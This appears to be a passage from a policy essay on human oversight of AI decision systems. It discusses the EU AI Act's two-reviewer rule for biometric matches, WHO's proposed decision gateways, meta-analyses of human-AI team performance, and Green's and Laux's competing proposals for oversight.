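Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a second human check for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two suitably skilled, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems.

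Either radiologist can report a bleed, so the second reader reduces misses but adds false alarms. A biometric match, by contrast, needs confirmation from both reviewers, so the second one prevents false matches but can also reject correct ones. Suppose software produces 100 matches, of which 20 are correct, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones.

| Review | False matches acted on | Correct matches acted on |
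|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| One reviewer | 8 | 18 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| Two reviewers, the second swayed by the first | 4 | 17.1 |

The last row shows what happens if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's verdict and agrees with half of the wrong confirmations and 95% of the right ones. The second check halves the number of people the organisation wrongly acts against, but an independent check would reduce it by 90%.

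The rule therefore depends heavily on the word "separately", which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The article doesn't expressly prevent the second reviewer from seeing the first one's verdict. According to Recital 73, which explains the rule, the two people can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic records of their separate checks may be sufficient. Two colleagues could probably produce such records by pressing "confirm" one after the other, without checking much.

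The software and the person checking its result may also rely on the same poor image. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software linked a blurry frame from a shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs. She had not witnessed the theft, only watched the same video, so her choice added little evidence to the software's match.

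The AI Act might not require two checks in a case like this, because the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An exception can be justified, for example when officers have only minutes to find a kidnapped child. But a false match in these areas can lead to arrest, detention or deportation.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, criticises the draft rule because legislators had not explained why biometric matches need two reviewers. He suggests that the rule may be meant to guard against one reviewer's bad motives. He argues that if the purpose is better judgement, there should be a third reviewer, because two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their opinions. This objection is weaker if the aim is only to prevent wrongful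 action. Two reviewers who disagree can't settle who is right, but they don't have to, because the rule then bars the deployer from acting.

### WHO's decision gateways

WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) proposes human checks on governments' use of AI to make health policy, for example to forecast hospital admissions or summarise research on a vaccine. It recommends "human-in-the-loop decision gateways" as one item in a list of seven, but does not define the phrase. These are presumably points at which a policy cannot proceed until people have approved the AI's contribution.

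In another passage, the paper recommends multidisciplinary panels to assess whether the methods are sound, whether the findings are relevant to the policy and what ethical problems they raise. Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI* (2026) presents the gateways and panels together. They would fit together well, since somebody has to decide whether a policy passes a gateway. But WHO doesn't specify who would appoint the panel, what evidence should lead it to refuse, or whether a minister could go ahead regardless, which would make the panel's role only advisory.

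Experts on a panel can also share a source of error. Suppose each of five experts is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. Now suppose they all rely on an AI-written summary that omits a crucial study on one question in ten, and misleads all five experts whenever it does. The majority is then right about 85% of the time, and adding experts could not raise this above 90%. WHO recommends combining automated searches with structured human verification. That would address the problem if the verifiers searched for missing studies themselves, but not if they only checked the studies in the summary.

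### Beating people is easier than beating the better of the two

Experiments on people working with AI usually combine one person with one system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

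The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would have averaged about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than the better of the people or the AI alone.

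The second comparison is stricter because the better performer can never score lower than the people alone. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. The combination was therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

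The difference between hotel reviews and birds matches the overall pattern. Where people were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an overseer tends to become less useful as the system becomes better than her at the task, which the limit on useful overrides also implies.

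The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to improve it when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 results concerned creation, so the gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

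The relevant comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. A hospital that could lawfully let the tool act alone should ask whether adding a radiologist improves on the tool. If the law requires a radiologist, the hospital can reasonably ask whether the tool improves on her unaided work. Neither comparison covers every purpose of oversight, because an overseer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she prevents the most harmful errors or takes over when the system fails.

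*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI. The preprint, dated 26 October 2026, pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The problem therefore persists with newer AI, but the figures don't show that it has grown, because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

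This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, perhaps only because they persuaded people to follow an AI that outperformed them. These associations don't establish causes, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

*AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to find papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a second agent, built on a different family of models, check a random sample. They acknowledge that models from different families can make similar errors, so the second agent may miss the first agents' mistakes, just as two radiologists can miss the same difficult scans.

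### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Governments often respond to the risks of an algorithm by requiring a person to supervise it. Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they follow algorithms too much or too little and judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. Green concluded that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems without correcting them.

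The second flaw follows from the first but does more damage. An agency that wants to use a doubtful program may satisfy critics by pointing to the official who approves each result. If the program then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability.

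The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how this can happen. WHO recounts that the government's use of an algorithm to assess benefits led to racial profiling and unjust accusations against thousands of families. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a civil servant reviewed the applications that the system rated as high-risk, but received no information about why it had done so. Without that information, the reviewer lacked the means to find the error.

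Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. If no evidence exists, it should run experiments with people using the algorithm. The public must then be able to review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved. Before using the child-welfare tool on real families, the county would have to test whether call workers can recognise faulty scores.

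This would reverse the burden of proof. At present, critics usually have to show that oversight has failed, often after people have suffered harm. The AI Act shifts that burden only partly. In its 2024 wording, Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess how certain high-risk systems may affect fundamental rights before using them and to describe their oversight measures, but it does not require evidence that the measures work.

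Green's first premise is too general if it means that people can't oversee algorithms at all. Child-welfare workers recognised many of the scores that were too low, and people improved on the AI in experiments where they were better at the task. Green accepts that some designs can help, such as having people judge before they see the algorithm's answer. His proposal doesn't need the stronger premise, because an agency has more reason to test its own oversight if oversight works in some places and fails in others.

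The testing requirement has practical difficulties. A small county may have too few cases to measure its reviewers' performance, and results from a larger county may not apply to its staff or records. Reviewers may also perform better in an experiment than in their usual work because they know researchers are watching. Refusing an algorithm may not be the cautious choice, because the existing human decisions may be worse. The agency would have to test those decisions by the same standard, or the procedure would favour existing practice.

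### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable and sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence, but he would put more safeguards around the overseer after an agency adopts the system. Democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, so they limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review what they do. He argues that AI oversight should treat overseers with the same distrust, because that gives people good reason to trust the system as a whole.

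He separates overseers who can influence a decision before it is made, such as a radiologist, from those who correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals board. Either kind of overseer may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The table applies his six principles for dealing with these problems to a county that scores reports of child abuse.

| Principle | Example | Possible drawback |
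|---|---|---|
| Justification | The county publishes evidence that call workers catch faulty scores | People may not agree on what counts as a fair decision |
| Periodic mandates | It appoints a new outside auditor every few years | Each auditor has to learn the system afresh |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide each appeal | They may repeat or amplify one another's errors |
| Limited powers | Separate bodies hear appeals and audit the software | Some work may go to a less competent body |
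| Legal challenge and accountability | Families can appeal or sue over a careless review | They need to know how the review was done |
| Transparency | The county publishes reviewers' results on test cases | Raw figures may mean little to the public |

Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more than competence. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on one client's fees, for example, but removes them just as they become familiar with the software. He derives the principles from democratic theory and reports no test of them. Several of the principles assume a public body that answers to citizens, so a private employer could adopt those only in part.

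His answer to Green is most persuasive on appeals and audits. Green's two stages take place before an agency adopts the algorithm, but the reviewers' caseload may double a year later. An appeals board could then reveal that reviews had become careless, but only if the affected people appealed, and families who never learn that an algorithm scored them are unlikely to.

### Oversight as one safeguard among several

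Another reply to Green is that an overseer doesn't have to be reliable on their own. Article 14(2) of the AI Act directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat human oversight as one part of a larger system of risk management, since it can't address every risk. A radiologist who catches only half of the bleeds the tool misses still catches 25 a year.

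Sometimes another safeguard should take precedence over the person. Laux gives the example of Airbus, which built flight systems that can overrule a pilot's input to prevent human error, whereas Boeing let pilots overrule the automation. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act should discourage human interference that would increase risk or worsen performance, but the final text of Article 14 contains no such provision.

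The argument for several safeguards works only if the overseer adds to the protection the others provide, rather than replacing part of it. Suppose the hospital relies on its radiologist to catch half of the missed bleeds and therefore buys a cheaper tool that misses 100 a year instead of 50. She catches 50 of the 100, so patients are no safer than they would have been with the better tool and no radiologist.

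Green's objection is strongest here, because the presence of an overseer can persuade a buyer or a regulator to accept a worse system, which weakens a separate safeguard. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the system to meet its accuracy standard without counting the overseer. If a system can be safe enough only with a person's help, as may be true of many diagnostic tools, the regulator should count only the share of errors that overseers have been shown to catch under working conditions.

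### Testing a whole arrangement

MASAI came closer than most studies to testing a complete arrangement, because it compared two whole screening workflows in ordinary use. But it varied only how the AI directed and marked the mammograms, not training, monitoring or accountability. The bail and child-welfare studies examined overrides, and the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on people doing a task with AI. None of these compares organisations that have all six components with organisations that lack some, so none can show whether the full arrangement prevents more harm.

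A trial could do this by assigning hospitals at random to introduce the full arrangement now or a year later. Suppose the usual arrangement leaves 12.5 missed bleeds per hospital each year and the full one halves this. If the counts varied only by chance, about four hospitals in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Hospitals also differ in their patients and staff, so the trial would need considerably more hospitals.

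Counting the missed bleeds would cost the most, because independent radiologists who couldn't see the tool's output would have to reread most of the scans, about 80,000 for eight hospitals the size of the invented one. Even then, the trial would show only whether the arrangement as a whole worked. To learn which of the six components mattered, researchers would probably have to remove one or two at a time, since there are 64 possible combinations.
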